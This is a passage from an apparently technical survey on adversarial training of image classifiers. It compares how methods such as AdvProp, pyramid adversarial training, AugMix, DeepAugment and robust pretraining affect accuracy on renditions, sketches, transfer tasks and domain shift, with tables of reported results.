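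Adversarial training improves ConvNeXt-L by 6 points on renditions and 5 on sketches. A weak baseline cannot explain this gain, because the standard version is already a strong network. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K adds about twice as much, 11 and 10 points, and also raises clean accuracy.

The ρ columns look quite different. Both kinds of pretraining leave a network close to the line, so it labels more drawings correctly mainly because it has become a better classifier in general. This fits an earlier result from Hendrycks and colleagues, who found in 2020 that ImageNet-21K pretraining raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R only from 36.1% to 37.2% and barely improved its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The robust networks are 16 to 20 points above the line. Weak baselines can inflate τ a great deal, but they don't explain the large ρ of robust networks.

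### Augmentation and training time in robust recipes

The robust ViT-B's training recipe also included techniques that don't involve adversarial attacks. It used RandAugment, which applies random image edits, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. It also softened the labels slightly and averaged the weights over the course of training. Liu and colleagues found that adding such techniques to the adversarial training of Swin-S, a smaller Swin transformer, raised clean accuracy from 73.9% to 76.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 55.6%. They did not repeat this test on renditions or sketches.

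In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2022), a plain ViT-B/16 gets 27.1% on ImageNet-R and 17.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. With RandAugment and better regularisation, but no adversarial images, it gets 38.2% and 29.1%, a gain of 11 to 12 points. So when a modern robust ViT beats an old standard one, some of the gain may come from the recipe rather than from adversarial training. The problem is smaller for Swin and ConvNeXt, whose standard training already uses most of these techniques.

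Research groups disagree on whether robust transformers need more augmentation or less. Mao and colleagues, who built the EasyRobust toolkit, removed RandAugment from their adversarial training of ViTs to avoid over-regularising them. Their robust ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 70.6%, about 3 points below the one in ARES-Bench.

Training time is a less likely explanation for the gain. Adversarial training uses several times as much computation as standard training, and a standard network might improve with the same amount. But Herrmann and colleagues report that longer training did not improve their ViT-B/16 when it was trained without adversarial images.

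The choice of recipe matters among robust ResNet-50s too. All the robust ResNet-50s in ARES-Bench get between 38% and 40% on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one with the same L-infinity budget of 4/255, and it got 31.4%, about 5 points below their standard ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, it got 74.9%, compared with 92.1% for the standard network. Two networks with the same architecture and budget can thus differ by 9 points on renditions, which is more than adversarial training adds to a typical ResNet-50.

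### AdvProp

If adversarial images are mainly useful as extra training data, a network should be able to learn from them without losing accuracy on clean images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) found a way to do this for convolutional networks in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They attributed the usual loss of accuracy to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's intermediate features by their mean and variance over a batch of images. The features of clean and adversarial images have different means and variances, so statistics computed over a mixture suit neither.

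Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of statistics:

1. Attack a batch of training images with projected gradient descent, with the network using the auxiliary set of statistics.
2. Run the clean batch through the network with the main set, and the attacked batch with the auxiliary set. The two batches share the convolutional weights.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.
4. When training ends, discard the auxiliary set and classify new images with the main one.

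AdvProp trains with small perturbation budgets, from 1/255 to 4/255. It raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% and its accuracy on repainted photographs from 21.8% to 26.6%. When clean and adversarial images shared one set of normalization statistics, accuracy on the repainted photographs was 25.1%, so about two thirds of that gain came from the adversarial images and the rest from the separate statistics. Taori and colleagues later measured 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, with a ρ of 7.5 points, for an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp.

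Several experiments make AdvProp look like data augmentation. On EfficientNet-B7, it added 0.9 points of clean accuracy to a basic recipe, while AutoAugment, a learned policy of image edits, added 0.5. Using both added 1.2, less than the sum of the two gains. The exact limit on the attack also mattered little. When Xie and colleagues dropped the projection step, which keeps the perturbation within the budget, the same network reached 85.3% clean accuracy. Small networks did best with the weakest attacks. These results would be unexpected if the benefit came from robustness within a particular budget, although the tests covered only clean accuracy.

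AdvProp probably leaves little resistance to attack, since the finished network classifies with the statistics of clean images. Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, and Mao and colleagues list AdvProp only as a method for distribution shift, so it is hard to tell whether the small ρ on renditions comes with a little adversarial robustness or none.

AdvProp's gain also depends on who trains the network. The 57.8% comes from a large EfficientNet and mostly reflects that network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Herrmann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with separate statistics and a pixel attack. Compared with their own standard run, clean accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.4%, ImageNet-R from 36.2% to 41.8% and ImageNet-Sketch from 23.4% to 27.0%. The toolkit version from Mao and colleagues barely beats a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

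### Pyramid adversarial training

AdvProp doesn't carry over directly to vision transformers, which have no batch normalisation. Herrmann and colleagues changed the attack instead. A pixel attack with a large budget can destroy the object in the picture, whereas a change in brightness alters every pixel a lot and leaves the object intact. Their pyramid attack combines large changes to whole tiles with small changes to single pixels:

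$$x_a=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\Big),\qquad m_{32}=20,\; m_{16}=10,\; m_1=1$$

The perturbation δ_s has one value per colour channel for each tile of s × s pixels. Training then runs as follows:

1. Augment the image with RandAugment and pick a label at random.
2. Take several gradient steps on all three perturbations to push the network towards that label. Attacks against the true label failed, because the ViT learned to read the answer from the perturbation itself.
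3. Limit each value to 6/255, multiply by m_s, and add the three layers to the image.
4. Train on the clean and the attacked image together, with the same units and layers switched off for both. (Dropout and stochastic depth switch off random units and layers during training to prevent overfitting.)

With these multipliers, a 32-pixel tile can shift by up to 120/255, nearly half the brightness range. That is 30 times the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255, but it applies only to changes that are uniform across a tile.

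Herrmann and colleagues also ran a control that most of this literature leaves out. They trained the same ViT-B/16 with random noise of the same two forms, so the only difference is whether the perturbation comes from an attack.

| Added to the training images | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.9% | 38.2% | 29.1% | 29.3% |
| Random pixel noise | 79.7% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 28.7% |
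| Random pyramid noise | 80.1% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 29.4% |
| Pixel attack, ε = 4/255 | 80.4% | 45.4% | 34.4% | 30.1% |
| Pyramid attack | 81.7% | 47.7% | 36.8% | 32.9% |
| Pyramid attack, no dropout on attacked images | 79.4% | 52.3% | 40.3% | 29.7% |

The attacks add 7 to 9 points on renditions and 5 to 8 on sketches, while random noise adds at most 1.6 on either set. Adversarial images therefore help more than ordinary noise augmentation because the attack searches for a harmful direction. Better clean accuracy accounts for part of the gain. By the two-point lines, the pyramid network's extra 1.8 points of clean accuracy should add about 4 points on each set, which leaves 5 points on renditions and 4 on sketches that clean accuracy does not explain.

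The last row is the best evidence in these experiments that robustness itself contributes. Without dropout on the attacked images, training updates the whole network on them but only a random part of it on the clean images. Herrmann and colleagues expect this to raise adversarial accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy did fall by 2.3 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 3.3, while accuracy on renditions and sketches rose by another 4.7 and 3.5 points. These changes brought the network closer to an ordinary robust model, which is better on drawings and worse on photographs. But Herrmann and colleagues write that adversarial robustness was not their aim, and their main results don't include accuracy under attack for any of these networks, so the link to robustness is an inference.

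### Smaller gains on stronger baselines

Training on attacked images helps less when the training recipe is already better. Herrmann and colleagues trained ViT-Ti, a very small transformer, with weak and with stronger RandAugment. The pixel attack added 8.9 points on ImageNet-R with the weak version and 4.8 with the stronger one. On ImageNet-Sketch, the gains were 5.1 and 2.9 points, respectively.

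Pretraining also reduces the gain on renditions. Pixel attacks during pretraining added 2.1 points for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, compared with 7.2 for the network trained on ImageNet alone. The pyramid attack added 4.9 points instead of 9.4. On sketches, however, the pyramid attack helped almost as much with pretraining (7.2 points) as without it (7.7). The pretrained networks also took larger input images, so the data is not the only difference between the two sets of runs.

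Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, tested a version of the method that needs less computation. Attacking each image separately makes training take up to seven times as much computation, so they learned one pyramid pattern for the whole dataset. The pattern starts at zero. At each training step, a single backward pass through the clean and perturbed images gives the gradients for both the network's weights and the pattern. The update changes the weights to lower the loss and the pattern to raise it. This takes about twice as much computation as standard training.

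On a ViT-S/16 with weak augmentation, the shared pattern raised clean accuracy from 72.9% to 74.6%, or to 74.9% with a shrinking budget. With RandAugment and Mixup, the baseline was already 79.9% and the gain fell to 0.3–0.4 points. A five-step pyramid attack on each image did no better, gaining 1.3 points over the weak baseline and 0.3 over the strong one.

With the strong recipe, the shared pattern added 1.8 points on ImageNet-R and between 1.5 and 2 on ImageNet-Sketch. A one-step attack on each image gave almost the same result on renditions. Both gains are far smaller than the 9 points Herrmann and colleagues found. The studies differ in network size, augmentation and number of attack steps, and it isn't clear which of these differences is responsible. It would be wrong to quote the 9-point gain as what a pyramid attack adds to transformers in general.

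### DeepAugment and AugMix

Training images can also become more varied without adversarial attacks. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced alongside ImageNet-R, passes each photograph through an image-to-image network, such as an autoencoder or a super-resolution network. It randomly alters that network's weights or activations, for instance by zeroing, negating or transposing some of them. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours, textures and distortions. The classifier trains on the original photographs and two distorted copies of the dataset.

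*AugMix* (2019) describes a method that applies several random chains of simple edits to an image and blends the results. Blending keeps the image recognisable, whereas a single long chain would ruin it. A second loss term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, penalises the classifier for giving different predictions for different versions of the same photograph. Like adversarial training, AugMix trains the classifier to give stable predictions when the image changes, but it picks the changes at random.

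In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, a standard ResNet-50 got 36.1% on ImageNet-R. AugMix raised this to 41.1%, DeepAugment to 42.2% and the two together to 46.8%. On ordinary photographs of the 200 classes, the combination lost 0.1 points. Taori and colleagues added these models to their testbed and found an effective robustness ρ of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101. Both exceed AdvProp's 7.5 and are about half the 22.7 of the best adversarially trained network. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet the combination had no effective robustness, so its pattern of gains looks much like that of adversarial training, without most of the loss in clean accuracy.

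Taori and colleagues also found that, among models that use a robustness method other than adversarial training, accuracy on corrupted images correlates well with ρ on ImageNet-R (r = 0.76). Many ways of making training images more varied, including adversarial attacks, seem to help with renditions.

The 2025 benchmark from Mao and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because it trains the same ResNet-50 with each method. The results below are for the toolkit's own versions.

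| Training images | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | 76.6% | 37.4% | 24.7% | 16.8% |
| AugMix | 77.8% | 43.3% | 29.8% | 17.2% |
| DeepAugment | 76.6% | 42.8% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| Photographs and repainted copies | 75.5% | 42.3% | 31.4% | 16.2% |

The three methods without an attacker beat AdvProp by 5 to 6 points on renditions and 5 to 7 on sketches, and they also beat the AdvProp network that its inventors released. On ObjectNet, the three methods and AdvProp score within a point of each other.

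Training length complicates this comparison. AugMix ran for 180 epochs and AdvProp for 105, while DeepAugment ran for 30 epochs on a dataset three times as large. The benchmark has no plain ResNet-50 trained for 180 epochs, so some of AugMix's lead may come from its longer schedule. Training length cannot explain DeepAugment's lead, because its 30 epochs involve about as many training steps as an ordinary 90-epoch run.

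The toolkit also includes RVT-S*, a transformer redesigned for robustness and trained without attacks. It gets 47.8% on renditions and 35.3% on sketches, within 2 points of the ViT-B/16 with discrete adversarial training, and is slightly more accurate on clean images. A better architecture can evidently bring most of the benefit of adversarial training.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP already has a strong baseline and varied training images. If adversarial robustness itself improved accuracy on renditions, making CLIP robust should raise its accuracy on them. Instead, the larger CLIP networks fine-tuned with TeCoA and FARE lost accuracy on renditions, and one suspected cause was overfitting to ImageNet.

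Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly test that suspicion in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on one million image–caption pairs from the web instead of ImageNet. An attack with a budget of 1/255 perturbs all the images in each batch together so that they no longer match their captions. Training then teaches the image network to restore the match, while two penalties keep its features and outputs close to those of clean images and of the original CLIP. They compared AdvFLYP with PMG-AFT, which fine-tunes on attacked, labelled ImageNet photographs and also penalises departures from the original CLIP.

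| ViT-B/32 network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8% | 65.1% | 39.5% | 33.3% | 6.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 61.7% | 59.9% | 36.9% | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| AdvFLYP | 52.4% | 60.4% | 37.1% | 22.4% | 42.5% |

Both methods make CLIP much harder to attack, but they lower its accuracy on unattacked images from all three shifted sets. The loss is about 5 points on renditions and 2.5 on sketches, but 11 to 12 on ObjectNet, where each network loses a third of its accuracy. Networks trained on ImageNet alone are also harmed most by adversarial training when backgrounds and viewpoints change, but unlike CLIP, they have a gain on drawings to offset the loss.

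AdvFLYP never trains on ImageNet and loses nearly as much on renditions as PMG-AFT does, so overfitting to ImageNet cannot be the whole reason for the loss. The attack may be responsible, or fine-tuning on a million pairs may damage a network that learned from 400 million, even without an attack. Xing and colleagues do not include a network fine-tuned on the same pairs without perturbations in this comparison. When Liu and colleagues started adversarial training from CLIP's weights, their ViT-B reached 69.0% clean accuracy, against 74.7% when they trained it from scratch, and it was also easier to attack.

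Web-scale training probably already gives CLIP most of the benefit that adversarial training gives an ImageNet network, which is less dependence on the textures of photographs. Adversarial training would then add little to CLIP besides its drawbacks. This would also explain why the gain shrinks with stronger augmentation and with pretraining, although no study has tested the explanation directly on CLIP.

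### Changing only the budget

The cleanest test varies only ε, with the architecture and recipe fixed. Gavrikov and Keuper's L-infinity series does this for the ResNet-50, and its best gains over the control were about 5 points on renditions and 1 on sketches. The gain on renditions is smaller than the combined gain from DeepAugment and AugMix, and smaller than the 9-point gap between robust ResNet-50s trained with different recipes.

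That series covers a single convolutional network trained with a basic recipe. Transformers have the largest reported gains and depend most on augmentation, so they should be tested the same way. Herrmann and colleagues varied the strength of attacks on ViT-B/16 but plotted the results only for ImageNet and corrupted images. Pixel attacks stopped helping beyond a certain size, while pyramid attacks kept improving accuracy at much larger sizes.

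A full experiment would train a ViT-B/16 at budgets from 0 to 8/255, with the same schedule and strong augmentation throughout. The zero-budget control would need as many clean and extra images per step as the other networks, so that it gets as much training. One series would train only on attacked images, as Mądry and colleagues did, and another on clean and attacked images together, as AdvProp does. A third would replace the attacks with random noise of the same size. The experiment would measure each network's accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, the matching ordinary photographs and under AutoAttack, with several runs per budget to estimate chance differences.

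If robustness causes the gain, ρ on renditions should rise with accuracy under attack in both adversarial series, and two networks that resist attack equally well should have a similar ρ even if their recipes differ. If adversarial images work as augmentation, the mixed series should gain on renditions even where its accuracy under AutoAttack is close to zero, and the gain should shrink as the other augmentation gets stronger. ViT-Ti and the shared pyramid pattern give some support to the augmentation explanation, while the dropout experiment favours the robustness explanation. Measuring the two pyramid networks under AutoAttack would be an easy way to check the robustness explanation.

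## When the transfer advantage holds

Whether robust pretraining helps on a new task depends on the perturbation budget, the detail in the new images, the width of the network and how much of it the developer retrains. It also depends on whether the developer wants higher accuracy on ordinary images or resistance to attack, because robust pretraining can improve one while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse.

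### Perturbation budget and image detail

Salman and colleagues give the best L2 budget as 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. For most of their other ten datasets, budgets about ten times smaller worked better. (Their figure for CIFAR-100 holds for full fine-tuning. With frozen features, all four of their architectures did best on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3.)

They explain the difference with a task in which a single pixel decides the class. The pixel is 0 in one class and δ in the other, and all other pixels are zero. A standard network should transfer perfectly however small δ is, because the classes never overlap. A robust network has learned to treat images less than ε apart as the same, so if δ is smaller than ε, it can't tell the classes apart. Tasks that depend on fine detail therefore need a small ε. The example exaggerates the loss, since adversarial training encourages a stable ImageNet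 label but doesn't force the network's features to be identical for such images.

CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to ImageNet size, usually 224 pixels. Each original pixel becomes a block of about 7 × 7 pixels, so a difference of δ in one pixel grows to an L2 length of about √49 · δ = 7δ. By this rough calculation, a signal in an enlarged CIFAR image can remain detectable under a perturbation budget seven times larger than the same signal in a sharp photograph can. The gap between the best budgets is of the same order of magnitude.

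To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all twelve datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged them again and trained new classifiers on frozen features. The table gives results for the ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Original images: standard | Original images: ε = 3 | Shrunk images: standard | Shrunk images: ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
| Flowers | 91.3% | 86.5% | 66.7% | 78.3% |
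| Caltech-256 | 82.2% | 75.4% | 42.7% | 59.8% |
| Food | 65.5% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Birds | 48.4% | 37.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 40.3% | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Textures | 68.1% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 79.4% | 58.0% | 79.5% |

On the original images, the network with ε = 3 is more accurate than the standard one on only three of the twelve datasets. On the shrunk images it is more accurate on all twelve, and ε = 3 is the best budget on nine of them. The curves of accuracy against ε, which had differed widely between datasets, now nearly all look like those of CIFAR.

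The experiment is good evidence that image detail matters, but the cause may differ from that in the one-pixel example. Enlarged thumbnails are blurry, and the robust networks in ARES-Bench need less fine detail to recognise an object. The standard network may just perform poorly on blurry images. Shrinking images also makes every network much less accurate, so it is not a worthwhile way to benefit from robust features when the photographs are sharp. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude stand-in for how fine-grained a task is and do not treat the result as final.

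Ignoring texture does not seem to be enough to produce the advantage. Salman and colleagues also transferred networks that couldn't rely on texture because they were trained on repainted photographs, and the robust networks outperformed them on every dataset compared.

### Network width

A wider network has more channels in each layer. Earlier work had found that extra width hurts transfer. Salman and colleagues found that, as width grows, transfer with frozen features stops improving or gets worse for standard networks but keeps improving for robust ones. The table compares ResNet-50s of normal, double and quadruple width.

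| Network | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, normal width | 75.8% | 57.9% | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Standard, double | 77.0% | 60.1% | 82.8% | 47.5% |
| Standard, quadruple | 77.9% | 57.7% | 82.7% | 45.5% |
| Robust (ε = 3), normal width | 62.8% | 79.4% | 75.4% | 37.1% |
| Robust, double | 66.9% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 38.2% |
| Robust, quadruple | 69.7% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 39.9% |

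Part of this contrast probably comes from ImageNet accuracy. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better, and quadrupling the width adds 6.9 points of clean accuracy to the robust network but 2.1 to the standard one. On the sharp photographs of Caltech-256 and birds, even the widest ε = 3 network trails the narrowest standard one.

Standard networks may not level off with width as they appear to, because the widest one may be the result of an unlucky training run. On CIFAR-100, it scores 15 points below the network of the same width trained with a perturbation budget of only 0.01. With full fine-tuning, standard networks also keep improving with width on some datasets, including Caltech-256, where accuracy rises from 84.2% to 85.6% and then 86.6%.

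### Frozen features and full fine-tuning

Salman and colleagues found gains several times larger with frozen features than with full fine-tuning. On the twelve shrunk datasets, where images don't differ in resolution, the ResNet-50 with ε = 3 beats the standard one by an average of 13.2 points with frozen features. After full fine-tuning, its average lead is 1.4 points, and it is ahead on eight datasets.

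A likely reason is that a new linear classifier can only reweight the features it receives, so it can't recover information that the new task needs but pretraining discarded. Fine-tuning changes the features themselves, so a standard network can learn to handle blurry images and a robust network can recover fine detail. If this is right, fine-tuning should shrink the losses from robust pretraining as well as the gains, and it does. Moving the ResNet-50 from standard training to ε = 5 lowers accuracy on birds by 17.4 points with frozen features and by 2.3 with full fine-tuning. On cars, the loss falls from 8.2 points to 1.7, and on CIFAR-100, the gain falls from 20.3 points to 1.4. Fine-tuning also leaves less room for improvement, as a fine-tuned standard network already gets 97.2% on CIFAR-10.

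Fine-tuning needs labelled images to rebuild features, which fits the finding of Utrera and colleagues that the robust advantage grows as labels become scarce.

Adversarial pretraining can also improve accuracy on altered images when it adds little on clean ones. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) compares networks pretrained on ImageNet with and without attacks, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C. The adversarially pretrained networks were more accurate with every fine-tuning method. The test is narrow, because the images are again enlarged thumbnails and the corruptions are synthetic, and robust CIFAR-10 networks already handle synthetic corruptions well.

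### Modern networks under adversarial fine-tuning

Newer comparisons of standard and robust pretraining cover many architectures besides ResNets, but they mostly concern developers who want the final network to resist attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 40 pretrained networks, five of them robustly pretrained, with 5 to 90 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned all 40 adversarially, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, on six small datasets of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, general objects and satellite images.

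They compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a loss that adds a penalty for changing the prediction under attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image x, KL measures how far the predictions for x and its attacked version x′ diverge, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. The guide then runs five tests on each fine-tuned network, using clean images, attacks in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and common corruptions. It ranks the networks mainly by a Borda score, which awards points for a network's rank in each of the 30 combinations of dataset and test. It also reports the sum of the 30 accuracies, which the table divides by 30 to give a mean accuracy. The table covers the five architectures that had both kinds of pretraining on the usual ImageNet, after 50 epochs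 of full fine-tuning with TRADES.

| Architecture | Standard pretraining | Robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| DeiT-S | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% |

DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, gains 21 points from robust pretraining, but ViT-B loses 11 and ConvNeXt-B hardly changes. Robust pretraining shows no general advantage, even though four of the five kinds of test use altered images. The pretraining recipes differ in more than the attack, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The best network was a standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21K), with a mean accuracy of 66%, and the best robustly pretrained network came ninth. All five robust networks were pretrained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, so the benchmark doesn't test robust pretraining on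 the larger dataset.

Robust pretraining did better when the researchers limited fine-tuning. Robustly pretrained networks took the top three places both when the researchers trained only a new linear layer and when they fine-tuned the whole network for just five epochs. These top networks were medium-sized, and their mean accuracies were low, at most about 30%. Robust pretraining did not help every network in these settings. After five epochs of fine-tuning with TRADES, the robustly pretrained ConvNeXt-B reached 11% and the standard one 21%.

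Increasing network size also helped less with robust pretraining than with standard supervised pretraining. From medium to large networks, the mean Borda score rose by 12% with robust pretraining and by 43% with standard pretraining, relative to the average score of the two sizes. The robust networks' mean accuracy stayed at about 40%. The apparent contradiction with the width results of Salman and colleagues may arise because they widened one architecture and fine-tuned it on clean images, whereas the guide averages over different architectures and fine-tunes on attacked ones.

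Both of the guide's scores combine accuracy on clean and attacked images, so they don't show which one robust pretraining improves. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) reports them separately and finds that adversarial fine-tuning of a standard network often fails outright. With a fixed budget of 4/255, a standard ConvNeXt-B reached 7.6% clean accuracy on aircraft. The attacks disrupt the features that the network would otherwise adapt to the new task, so learning starts late. In 50 epochs of training at this budget, validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Final accuracy was lower when learning started later.

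Their remedy is to raise the budget gradually. At epoch t, training uses the budget α(t) · ε, where

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

The network first learns the task on clean images and trains against the full attack only in the last quarter of the run. The table shows results at 4/255.

| Pretrained network | Budget during fine-tuning | Aircraft: clean | Aircraft: attacked | Caltech-256: clean | Caltech-256: attacked |
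|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, standard | Fixed | 7.6% | 4.5% | 83.3% | 61.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, standard | Rising | 78.4% | 38.0% | 89.4% | 61.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | Fixed | 78.3% | 62.0% | 85.2% | 67.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | Rising | 80.2% | 49.7% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | Rising | 53.1% | 11.1% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50, robust | Fixed | 63.1% | 41.8% | 71.3% | 48.8% |

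For the ConvNeXt-B, the rising budget removes nearly all of the robust network's advantage on clean images but not its advantage under attack, where the robust network with a fixed budget leads by 24 points on aircraft. The robust ResNet-50 is far better under attack on both datasets, but its clean accuracy is higher on aircraft and lower on Caltech-256. In this setting, robust pretraining therefore seems to mainly improve resistance to attack, and much of its apparent benefit for clean accuracy came from fine-tuning standard networks poorly. The late start may also help explain why robust networks led the guide's ranking after five epochs of fine-tuning but not after 50.

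### The same classes in a new style

In transfer learning, the developer has labelled images of the new task. In domain generalisation, the classes stay the same but the images come from a new source or style, and the developer has none of them during training. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether adversarial training helps with domain generalisation. They took a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet pretraining, trained it on all but one of a dataset's domains, half on clean images and half on images attacked within 2/255, and tested it on the remaining domain. The table gives accuracy without and then with adversarial training. The attack in the last column is AutoAttack.

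| Dataset | What changes between domains | Clean, training domains | Clean, new domain | Attacked, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 94.7% → 92.8% | 80.2% → 75.3% | 0.3% → 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 77.1% → 72.0% | 58.9% → 52.2% | 0.0% → 34.0% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 84.3% → 79.7% | 74.6% → 69.2% | 0.0% → 47.1% |
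| TerraIncognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 86.7% → 71.6% | 44.1% → 27.5% | 0.0% → 4.0% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on the new domain in all four datasets. Most of this loss also appears on the training domains, so much of it reflects a general drop in accuracy. Resistance to attack carries over well, except to new camera locations, where backgrounds change and clean accuracy also falls most. Networks trained with TRADES resisted attack better than those in the table, but were less accurate on clean images of the new domain in three of the four datasets.

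The PACS result is surprising because robust ImageNet networks gain accuracy on cartoons and paintings. One possible reason is that the network already trains on several styles. If the training images include drawings, a network has less need of adversarial training to stop it relying on photographic texture. Similarly, CLIP gained nothing on renditions from adversarial fine-tuning. The single score for each dataset may also combine a gain on sketches with a loss on photographs. Alhamoud and colleagues instead emphasise that the transfer studies let the network learn from the new images, while their own study did not.

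A developer often has images in the new style but no labels for them. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied this case with ResNet-50s in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They fine-tuned standard and robust networks on labelled images in one style, and most of their methods also used unlabelled images in the new style to make the features similar across both. The robust network had lower clean accuracy, by 4 to 20 points, in all 18 combinations of three datasets and six training methods. These figures may overstate how much accuracy is lost through robust pretraining, because the researchers reported the networks that resisted attack best. Networks pretrained with a small perturbation budget lost little clean accuracy on VisDA-2017, where training images are simulated and test images are real.

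### Resistance to attack after fine-tuning on clean images

Awais and colleagues fine-tuned robust networks without any adversarial images, and many of the networks kept much of their resistance to attack. On VisDA-2017, replacing a standard network with a robust one in one method raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 74.2% to 68.0%. Shafahi and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning a whole network on clean images destroys its resistance.

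Shafahi and colleagues also measured how much of a network a developer can retrain before this happens. They divided a robust CIFAR-10 network into 17 blocks, reset different numbers of blocks at the end of the network, and retrained only those on clean images. Retraining the last few blocks did not reduce accuracy under attack, and retraining only the final normalisation block and the classifier raised it slightly. Once they retrained beyond a certain depth, accuracy under attack dropped suddenly. The resistance therefore comes mainly from the earlier features. How far fine-tuning changes those features may explain why the two studies disagree, though neither tested this directly.

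Similarity between the old and new tasks also matters. Shafahi and colleagues pretrained a robust network on half the classes of CIFAR-100, froze it and trained a new classifier on top. Accuracy under attack was 25.2% on the same classes and 15.9% on the other half. With few images per class, frozen robust features beat adversarial fine-tuning of the same ImageNet network on both clean and attacked images, and used a third as much computation. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave better resistance to attack. According to the theory in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, a robust prediction on a new task needs more examples than an ordinary one of the same quality.

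Developers who want both outcomes can fine-tune a network while holding its features close to robust ones. Shafahi and colleagues did this with a penalty on changes to the features. Awais and colleagues instead train the network so that pairs of images which look similar to a robust network also look similar to the one being trained. For a batch of b images, they collect the similarities between all pairs into a matrix G for each network and add the penalty

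$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{b^2}\,\big\|G_{\text{robust}}-G_{\text{trained}}\big\|_F^2$$

at several layers, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. On VisDA-2017, the method that had reached 68.0% clean and 41.7% attacked accuracy with a robust starting network reached 72.0% and 43.5% with this penalty. Clean accuracy was then about 2 points below that of the standard network.

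The accuracy under attack reported in these two fine-tuning studies may be somewhat too high, because both rely mainly on projected gradient descent with 20 steps. Shafahi and colleagues saw this problem when they put a classifier with five hidden layers on top of a standard network. Its accuracy was 6.6% under projected gradient descent but zero under a different attack. The networks with robust features resisted both attacks.
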